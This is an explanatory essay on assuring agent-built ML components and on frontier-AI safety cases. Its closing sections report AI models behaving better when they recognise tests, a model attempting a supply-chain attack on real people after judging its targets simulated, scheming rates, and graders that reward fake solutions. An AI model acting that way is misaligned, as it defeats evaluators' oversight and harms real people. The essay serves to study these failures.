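### Measuring the ratio for one builder and one verifier

The coincident-failure ratio has an equivalent form that is easier to measure. It is the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own errors, divided by its miss rate on errors that came from somewhere else. A team can estimate it for a labeller and a checker in four steps:

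1. **Choose one kind of error,** such as a person with no box around them.
2. **Collect the builder's own errors.** The agent labels 2,000 random images, and people who haven't seen its labels decide the right answers. Suppose the agent missed someone in 40 images.
3. **Plant other errors.** Someone unconnected with the builder takes 200 other random images with correct labels and deletes a box from each.
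4. **Run the verifier on everything,** including correctly labelled images to count false alarms. Suppose it misses 13 of the agent's 40 errors and 20 of the 200 planted ones.

The miss rates are 32.5% and 10%, so the ratio is 3.25. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 6. The team can conclude that the two agents share blind spots, but it can't tell to what extent. Halving the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale would take about four times as many errors of each kind, so people would have to check 8,000 images.

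The ratio depends on which images contain the planted errors. If they are all on hard images, the verifier might miss 55% of them, and the ratio would be 0.59. The pair would then appear better than independent, although neither agent had changed. Planting errors only on clear, sunny images would exaggerate the overlap. Random images avoid both problems, though a deleted box may still be easier to notice than a natural mistake.

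The ratio also doesn't measure how many errors the verifier catches. A verifier that misses 90% of all errors, whoever made them, has a perfect ratio of 1. The safety case should also report the escape rate, which here is 13 in 2,000, or 0.65%.

Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of error, since a checker may be independent when checking for misplaced boxes but not for missed people. The team should measure again whenever either model changes, and keep the test cases secret because an agent could learn to handle them. Ghanem leaves the acceptable limit to the person accountable for the system.

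Measurement becomes impractical when errors are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical software needs. If the builder erred once in 100,000 cases, collecting 40 of its errors would take about four million cases. The cautious choice is then to give the verifier no numerical credit and use the builder's own error rate, as if the verifier caught nothing.

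## Replacing development records with evidence about the finished component

If an assessor can give little credit to an agent's written reasons, and none to an AI verifier for very rare errors, they can examine the finished detector more closely and give less weight to how it was developed. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends this for certification in general, arguing that standards should concentrate on the trained model's properties and should not impose a type of model or a training technique.

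The proposal suits development agents, but some safety claims need more testing than anyone can do.

### What a run of successful tests can show

The 3/n bound comes from the probability that a component with failure rate p passes all of n independent trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this probability drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. That many trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

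| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | The detector's allowance for missed people |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | The allowance for all the car's sensors together |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Aviation's usual target, per flight hour, for catastrophic failures |

At one flight hour per trial, the last row would keep 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 342 years.

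A good component can also fail the test by bad luck. A detector that misses one person in 2,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. The team can allow for one miss by planning about 4,740 encounters, but it has to choose that number before the test starts, because extending the run after a miss gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

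In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini in London, concluded that some software that must almost never fail would need an infeasible amount of testing before failure-free operation alone could give enough confidence in it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises this conclusion.

DO-178 was already about a decade old when the papers appeared, so they explain aviation's reliance on process more than they caused it. Pai notes that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software, although hardware has numerical targets. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to demand both numerical targets and a rigorous process.

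### How much testing a good process can save

Process evidence traditionally came without a number, so nobody could say how many tests a careful process was worth. Conservative Bayesian inference supplies one. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states in advance how likely every possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities with the test results. Few assessors could defend such a complete list. Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask for much less:

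- a target ε, which is the failure rate the developers were aiming for;
- θ, the assessor's confidence before testing that the component meets ε;
- a floor, which is the lowest failure rate that any real component could have.

Countless sets of starting beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. If n trials produce no failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

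θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

The formula compares two detectors that could both have produced the clean run, one that barely meets the target and one that is barely unacceptable. Simulation results or the record of similar systems could justify the value of θ. For example, an assessor could ask what fraction of systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults.

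Suppose that the pedestrian detector may miss one person in 1,000, that its developers aimed for one in 10,000, and that the assessor wants 95% confidence:

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

This shows how much extra testing a weaker development record requires. If a good engineering team's record would justify 90% confidence and an agent's record only 50%, the agent's detector needs 2,440 more clean encounters, which is feasible for a carmaker. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same loss of confidence raises the requirement from 830 million trials to 3.3 billion, and neither is practical.

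*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level, but the reduction is largest when θ is already close to the required confidence. When θ is 94%, the detector needs only 214 encounters, and nearly all the assurance comes from whatever justified the 94%.

With θ at 90% and a floor of one miss in a million, a single miss raises the number of encounters required from 830 to about 7,700. The miss casts doubt on the assessor's belief that the detector was probably excellent, because an excellent detector should hardly ever miss anyone in a run that short.

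According to Salako and Muhammad (2026), the kind of failure matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* analyses a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In one case, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred, and takes the most cautious view, needs about 10 trillion further failure-free decisions to regain confidence. Ignoring the kind of failure reduces the number required by a factor of about 1,000, so the simpler analysis is falsely reassuring.

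### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer specifies a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from one photograph by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel, and a condition on the output, such as "still reports the pedestrian". A tool then works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron could take.

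These ranges are usually too wide. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a tool that bounds them separately calculates a range of −1 to 1. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the tool picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive and analyses each case separately. Fifty such neurons could in principle produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion.

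An annual competition shows how far the tools have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the best tool on each set, where "settled" means that it found a proof or a counterexample:

| Networks | Question | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each | Does the advice to turn obey a rule over a range of flight states? | 186 of 186 |
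| Three networks from Collins Aerospace that predict how long a part will last | Does the estimate behave properly as sensor readings change? | 62 of 62 |
| Two classifiers of 32 × 32-pixel images, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers | Does the label survive tiny changes to the pixels? | 160 of 200 |
| Six smaller image classifiers that developers trained for provable robustness | The same | 38 of 60 |

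The last two sets favour hard cases, so the tools would do better on ordinary images, but the pedestrian detector is still far beyond what they can handle. The competition's object detector is a cut-down network that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and a typical 1920 × 1080 camera frame has about 770 times as many. One set includes a network with 138 million weights, but some of its questions concern a single changed pixel. Another set concerns camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. These tests provide little evidence about whether the detector would recognise a person at dusk.

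Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, one such network was right 83.5% of the time, and a leading tool could prove that 66.0% of its answers were both right and stable against changes of 2 brightness steps. For changes of 8 steps, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks are right more than 95% of the time on these photographs.

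The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, 8 of the 13, including the overall winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. Vibecheck came second. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from plain-language instructions. It settled 3,108 questions, compared with the winner's 3,164, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. An assessor should still prefer a proof that a small, separate program can check, whoever wrote the tool. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually.

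Robustness tests have no such size limit, since they only have to run the network. Testers can apply fog or blur, or use a search program that looks for the small change most likely to cause an error. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because standard searches can miss errors that exist. They struggle, for example, to find the counterexamples deliberately hidden in the networks of one competition set. Coverage counts also work at any size, but they only show which listed conditions nobody tested.

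### Building the argument around the product

With proofs out of reach and tests limited, an assessor needs a way to combine partial evidence. In 2016 the FAA started looking for a minimum set of properties that would justify certifying any product that had them all. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the three Overarching Properties that resulted:

- **Intent:** the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
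- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

None of these depends on who developed the product. To show intent, people still have to notice what the definition leaves out. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that make a detector trigger braking for a face on a bus advertisement the way a reviewer can identify an unrequested function in ordinary code. Testers therefore have to look for the unwanted behaviour.

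The white paper describes the properties as too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) says that they are hard to enforce without a clear checklist and that the approach was not yet widespread. They work better as the three top-level claims of a safety case than as a replacement for one.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) try to make the argument more rigorous by making each step deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. A team that argues a detector is safe because it is safe in each of eight conditions would then also need evidence that there are no other conditions.

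In the practical method Chen and colleagues describe, an argument may use five kinds of step: making a claim more specific, replacing it with an equivalent one, splitting it up, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Developers also write down "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and must either answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For the detector, one defeater might be that all the test videos come from one city, and another might be that the agent read the verification files.

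This suits agent-built components, because a doubt about the agent's log is recorded as an entry that somebody has to answer. Agents could probably also suggest good defeaters. But Chen and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to ensure that a case covers every relevant argument, so a missing defeater can go unnoticed.

### Strong guards around weakly assured parts

Tan summarises a 2025 argument by Bloomfield and Rushby that a system's architecture should compensate where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, such as a learned one. For example, a guard with strong assurance could check the component while it runs, or a second component of a different design could back it up.

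In the version that Salako and Muhammad describe, a learned "doer" proposes what the vehicle should do, a "checker" approves or rejects the proposal, and a "fallback" takes over after a rejection. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that the safety subsystem has a simple job, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, and may not need machine learning. If it doesn't, engineers can verify it by conventional means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) also includes a run-time switch in its design for learned flight software.

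AI agents could write the guard. One controller in the study by Wei and colleagues is a safety governor that overrides an underwater vehicle's operator to avoid a collision. It has four modes and 613 lines of code, and formal verifiers passed the final version in every run. A guard for the car might be a rule of similar size that applies the brakes whenever the radar detects an object on the crossing within stopping distance.

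A guard can also greatly reduce testing. Showing directly that the camera and radar together miss at most one person in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a miss. Showing that the detector misses at most one in 1,000 takes 3,000, and showing that the radar misses at most one in 100 takes 300. If the two fail independently, about 3,300 encounters are enough to support the same one-in-100,000 limit.

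That saving depends entirely on the two components failing independently. With a coincident-failure ratio of 3.25, the value in the earlier labelling example, the pair would miss one person in about 31,000. The guard also has to avoid false alarms. If it braked wrongly at one crossing in 100, a car that passes 50 crossings a day would brake unnecessarily about once every two days, and drivers would want to switch the guard off.

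### Staged operation

A team can collect the 300,000 encounters without endangering anyone by running both sensors in "shadow mode", in which the sensors record their decisions while a person drives. If 100 cars each meet 50 pedestrians a day at crossings, the collection takes two months.

Shadow mode can't show how pedestrians react to a car that brakes by itself, so the next step is a small release. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", which uses safe operation so far to justify a limited amount more. Suppose the shadow run had no joint misses, which supports a joint-miss rate below one in 100,000 encounters. Ten cars would then have at most 0.15 expected joint misses in a month of 15,000 encounters, and a hundred cars would have at most 1.5 in 150,000. The company can decide before each step whether it accepts that risk.

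Judging the results is harder once the car acts. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have saved someone. Engineers have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used.

### Objections to relying on the product

The trials may not be independent, because a hundred cars on the same routes meet the same commuters every morning. If each person accounts for ten encounters that succeed or fail together, 3,000 encounters amount to 300 independent trials and support only a claim of at most one miss in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

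*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when a cautious assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a growing run of successes can eventually lower confidence. Salako and Muhammad get the same result for their monitor, since a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. A practical response is to count each person once and spread the encounters over many places and seasons.

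**The tests may not match real use.** As Pai explains, a frozen network's failure rate depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose the detector misses one person in 2,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk. If 2% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses about one in 1,450 overall and meets its target. In winter, when 15% happen at dusk, the same detector misses about one in 520. The team should report a miss rate for each condition and keep measuring how common each condition is on the road.

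**The monitor may miss the same things as the component.** Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that is inside the operational design domain but that the model may never have learned. A monitor that relies on the detector's own measure of familiarity could miss the same gap. Radar is a better monitor because it measures something different, but the team should test it on people the detector actually missed. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, finding 30 such people takes about 30,000 encounters.

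**Every retrained detector is a new product.** An agent can build a new version each week, much faster than a fleet can test one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend their method to such changes, but the assessor must then justify a belief about how the new version's failure rate relates to the old one's. A guard helps because it can stay the same while the detector changes.

**Evidence about the finished component also depends on a process.** This objection is correct, and it shows that an assessor still needs some records, though less those of design than those of how the team hid the test data, checked the labels and counted the attempts.

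### How much process evidence each level still needs

The amount of process evidence should depend on how much of the necessary testing a team can do. The same formula gives the confidence that all other evidence must supply, assuming no failures, a final confidence of 95% and a target ten times stricter than the claim:

| Share of the 3/p trials completed | Confidence needed before testing |
|---|---|
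| All | 56% |
| Half | 83% |
| A tenth | 94% |
| A hundredth | 95% |

Below about a tenth, testing adds almost nothing, and other evidence has to carry the whole claim. Applied to aviation's levels and their customary targets per flight hour, this suggests the following rule:

| Level and target | What testing can do | Process evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| D: 1 in 1,000 | Support the whole claim | An approved requirement, protected test data, a frozen version, and a log of every verification attempt |
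| C: 1 in 100,000 | Support the claim if a guard shares the burden | All of the above, plus a complete log of training runs, a recipe that others can rerun, and experiments behind the main design choices |
| B and A: 1 in 10 million, 1 in a billion | Very little | Full conventional assurance for a guard without machine learning, with the learned part relied on only as far as level C allows |

The top row is already realistic. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel found in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that a low-criticality learned system can meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. The bottom row is strict because no development log, from an agent or a person, could plausibly justify 95% confidence that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours.

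Under the rule, level D is enough for the pedestrian detector if it only highlights people on the driver's display and the company can show that drivers don't come to depend on it. If it brakes the car on its own, it belongs at level A or B, and the company shouldn't release it based only on tests and an agent's records.

With the radar guard, the detector falls under level C. The agent's explanation for choosing 34 layers can be left out, because the ablations and retraining runs are better evidence for that choice. The run log is still required, since an assessor needs it to check whether the agent trained on test images. If the assessor starts at even odds, the detector needs 3,270 clean encounters with different people. Good results from the experiments and the retraining might justify starting at 90%, which would reduce the number to 830. The camera and radar together then need the 300,000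 encounters in shadow mode, because nobody has shown that they fail independently.

If the detector misses someone during the first run, the engineers should find out who it was before they recalculate anything. If the person was using a wheelchair, the training data or the requirement probably has a gap, and the count has to restart from zero for the retrained detector.

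## Whether the frameworks extend to general-purpose AI models

A car's engineers define the single task of its pedestrian detector, but the language model behind the agents that built the detector can also write tax software, answer chemistry questions and help train its own successor. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that AI already speeds up parts of the research behind OpenAI's next models, although AI systems do not yet improve themselves without people. If earlier models choose a new model's training data, write its training code and grade the results, the new model's assessor faces the same difficulties as the detector's assessor. The new model's assessor also usually has no equivalent of the car, whose hazards define what "safe" means for the detector.

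AMLAS still fits some uses of a general-purpose model fairly well. If a carmaker adds a voice assistant that can open the windows and set the cruise control, the hazards, the environment and the limits on what the assistant can do all depend on the car. The frameworks stop fitting when a company wants to assure the model itself, which it offers to almost anyone for almost any purpose.

### What the frameworks exclude

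According to Hawkins and colleagues, safety is meaningful only within a wider system and its operating context. They give the example of a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. Its predictions depend heavily on each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand for beds. A general-purpose model is used in thousands of such settings, and its developer knows about few of them.

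EASA's exclusion is easier to miss because Issue 02 of its Concept Paper covers machine learning, including deep learning, and a large language model is a deep network. But EASA classes generative AI that uses language models as hybrid AI, its term for combinations of different AI approaches, and leaves that category to later issues. Wider coverage wouldn't solve the main problem. EASA's objectives start from an operational design domain and from requirements that system engineers allocate to the constituent, and nobody can list the parameters and ranges of everything a person might type.

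### What each AMLAS stage would demand

In stage 1, the vehicle's engineers pass on a hazard they have already analysed. Developers of general-purpose models have no such engineers and take many of their hazards from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the catastrophic risks in California's frontier AI law and the systemic risks in the EU AI Act. These categories identify harms, but AMLAS also requires developers to find the specific failures through which a component would contribute to them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looks for these failures with an established method that considers unsafe interactions between the parts of a system as well as broken parts.

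The boundaries of the categories are also disputed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss a definition of catastrophic harm that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They ask whether a badly specified goal, which engineers have long recognised as a hazard, would count only once the damage reached billions of dollars, and who would decide.

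Stage 1 is easier when the decision is whether to continue a training run, because the laboratory then serves as the host system. The laboratory has sandboxes, monitors, networks and staff, and engineers can trace a hazard such as "a model in training reaches the internet" to particular failures.

Stage 2 needs numbers like the detector's 93%, which was derived from an accepted risk, a stopping distance and a count of camera images. There is no way to derive a comparable number for "the model doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon", because nobody knows how many people will try or how much help would be enough. Feakins and colleagues add that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would give an unacceptable risk. They point to a British principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk keeps reducing it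 until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is workable for a nuclear plant, where engineers can estimate the cost and the benefit, but a company would be guessing at both for a general-purpose model.

Many developers therefore compare the new system with an existing one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing system has often never been certified either. Relying on this comparison is like requiring a new detector to miss no more people than last year's without knowing how many last year's missed.

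Most of the data properties in stage 3 presuppose a task. A model that learns to predict the next word from a vast, largely uncurated body of text has no single task for the data to be relevant to. A team can still specify what the data should leave out, such as information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though Feakins and colleagues accept that the scale of the data makes complete removal impossible.

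Reinforcement learning gives the team more to inspect, because it trains the model on tasks with graders. A grader that rewards a fake solution resembles a wrong label. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for agents to find and repair tasks with such graders. If those agents run on an earlier model from the same family, they may overlook loopholes that the new model later exploits.

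Using earlier models to build a new one weakens the stage 4 argument most. The detector's team could rely on about 60 extra training runs instead of an agent's stated reasons. A company can't train a frontier model 60 more times, so it has to test its design choices on smaller models and argue that the results carry over. They may not, because, according to Lee and colleagues, new capabilities can emerge with scale without anyone having specified them. The company can at least keep good records. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require tamper-proof storage of agents' transcripts from reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use.

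Stage 5 calls for verification data that was not used to train the model. Developers can come closest to meeting this requirement when the claim is narrow. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to an "inability" argument, which holds that a model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks because it lacks the skill. To test this argument, verifiers need difficult, private tasks and need to try hard to elicit the model's best performance. The argument no longer holds once a new version has the skill.

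Stage 6 transfers best, since error logs, whole-system tests and monitoring in service make sense for any model. However, several companies share the work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, leaves out the companies that build products on frontier models. Lee and colleagues note that those companies may have no control over updates to the model. The model in the carmaker's voice assistant could therefore change the day after the carmaker finishes its safety case.

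### What the new safety cases keep and drop

Habli co-wrote both AMLAS and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so the paper offers a view from inside the older tradition. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the recent work on frontier AI has borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. The typical argument in this work is that the developer tested the finished model and found no dangerous behaviour. They respond that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, and that this justification fails if AI safety cases use none of those industries' techniques.

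Their own example starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It addresses two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after release. In the CBRN example, developers accept that some dangerous information will remain in the training data, train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and then train it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

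The example shows how the method works, but a real case would also need an argument that two hazardous events are enough. The remaining risk could also be large. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An assessor who wouldn't accept a detector that misses one person in 100 should also hesitate to accept that lower rate.

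Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, take nearly the opposite approach. They describe a shift from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour, and from a complete argument to one that teams keep revising. Their templates link each claim to evidence and to events that should trigger an update. They tried the approach on a government system for evaluating tenders. That system has an owner, a purpose and a human process to compare it with, so the trial provides little evidence about how the approach would work for a model released for general use.

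OpenAI has taken up safety cases as company policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. 卜 describes how the guidelines are meant to work:

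- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
- Another team member writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior reviewers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- A new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

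In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach across a model's life, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

| Approach | Keeps | Drops or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Feakins and colleagues | Hazard analysis, GSN, a named risk owner, evidence from the whole life of the system | Requirements from a host system; most formal proof |
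| Lee and colleagues | Claims tied to evidence, with versions that auditors can trace | Completeness before release; justification by design |
| OpenAI | A written argument before work proceeds, independent challenge, rules for changes | Approval by an outside authority; a claim to aviation's rigour |

The vetoes and automatic pauses are stronger than anything in AMLAS, which does not name anyone with the power to stop development. But the people who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants to develop the model. Although auditors can check the case, the company makes the decision.

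### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Feakins and colleagues want more evidence from development, but earlier models weaken that evidence when they design the training pipeline. For the detector, the remedy was to rely more on tests of the finished component, which works because a frozen detector processes a verification image exactly as it would process the same image on the road. A language model, however, may recognise a test, perhaps because the scenario is too neat, and behave differently.

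Anthropic investigated this with tools that read a model's internal states. The readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and in 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

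A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who had used only the labelled version of the task would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, so the size of the drop may not hold elsewhere.

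A model's awareness that it is being tested also weakens the statistical evidence from trials without failures. Three thousand such trials normally support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Suppose the model recognised 43% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only 1,710 trials would then count, and the limit would rise to about one in 570. If it recognised 95%, the limit would be one in 50. Evaluators can't make this correction reliably, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The problem is probably worst for the most serious hazards, since evaluators can't stage a real catastrophe and have to rely on invented scenarios.

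A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people outside the test. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that others rely on. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed the setting was simulated.

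Tests of such a model therefore provide much stronger evidence against a safety case than for one. Evaluators can recover some of the lost support by running each test with and without cues that it is a test, as peralice did, and reporting the difference. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but by then the model can already do harm.

### Transferable discipline or false comfort

The argument for extending the frameworks is that they make a team name its hazards, say who accepts the remaining risk, and set out a safety case that others can challenge. Feakins and colleagues value writing one partly because it shows the builders where their own work has gaps. None of this requires a coverage grid or a threshold like 0.93. A safety case would be useful for a pipeline designed by earlier models, because the team would have to list the decisions those models made and the evidence for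 each.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Engineers have long called this danger "paper safety", meaning a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer for a careful company, but a hurried one can produce the same diagrams, and their association with aviation may make them seem more credible than they are. Confidence in aviation safety also came from decades of learning from accidents, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI might leave no chance to learn.

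The objection is strongest against the claim that a general-purpose model is safe to release. The detector's team could make up for weak development records with better tests, and for limited tests with a radar. For a general-purpose model, both the records and the tests are weak, and no backup system covers everything the model might do once released. The discipline is more useful for narrower claims, such as that a model in training can't reach the internet. These claims mostly concern networks and access controls that engineers know how to check.

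An honest safety case for releasing a general-purpose model, drawn in GSN, would have hollow diamonds under some of its most important goals, showing that those claims are unsupported. One would be the goal that the model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is testing it. A company that shows these gaps and limits what the model can access and who can use it accordingly has a better safety case than one whose diagram looks complete.
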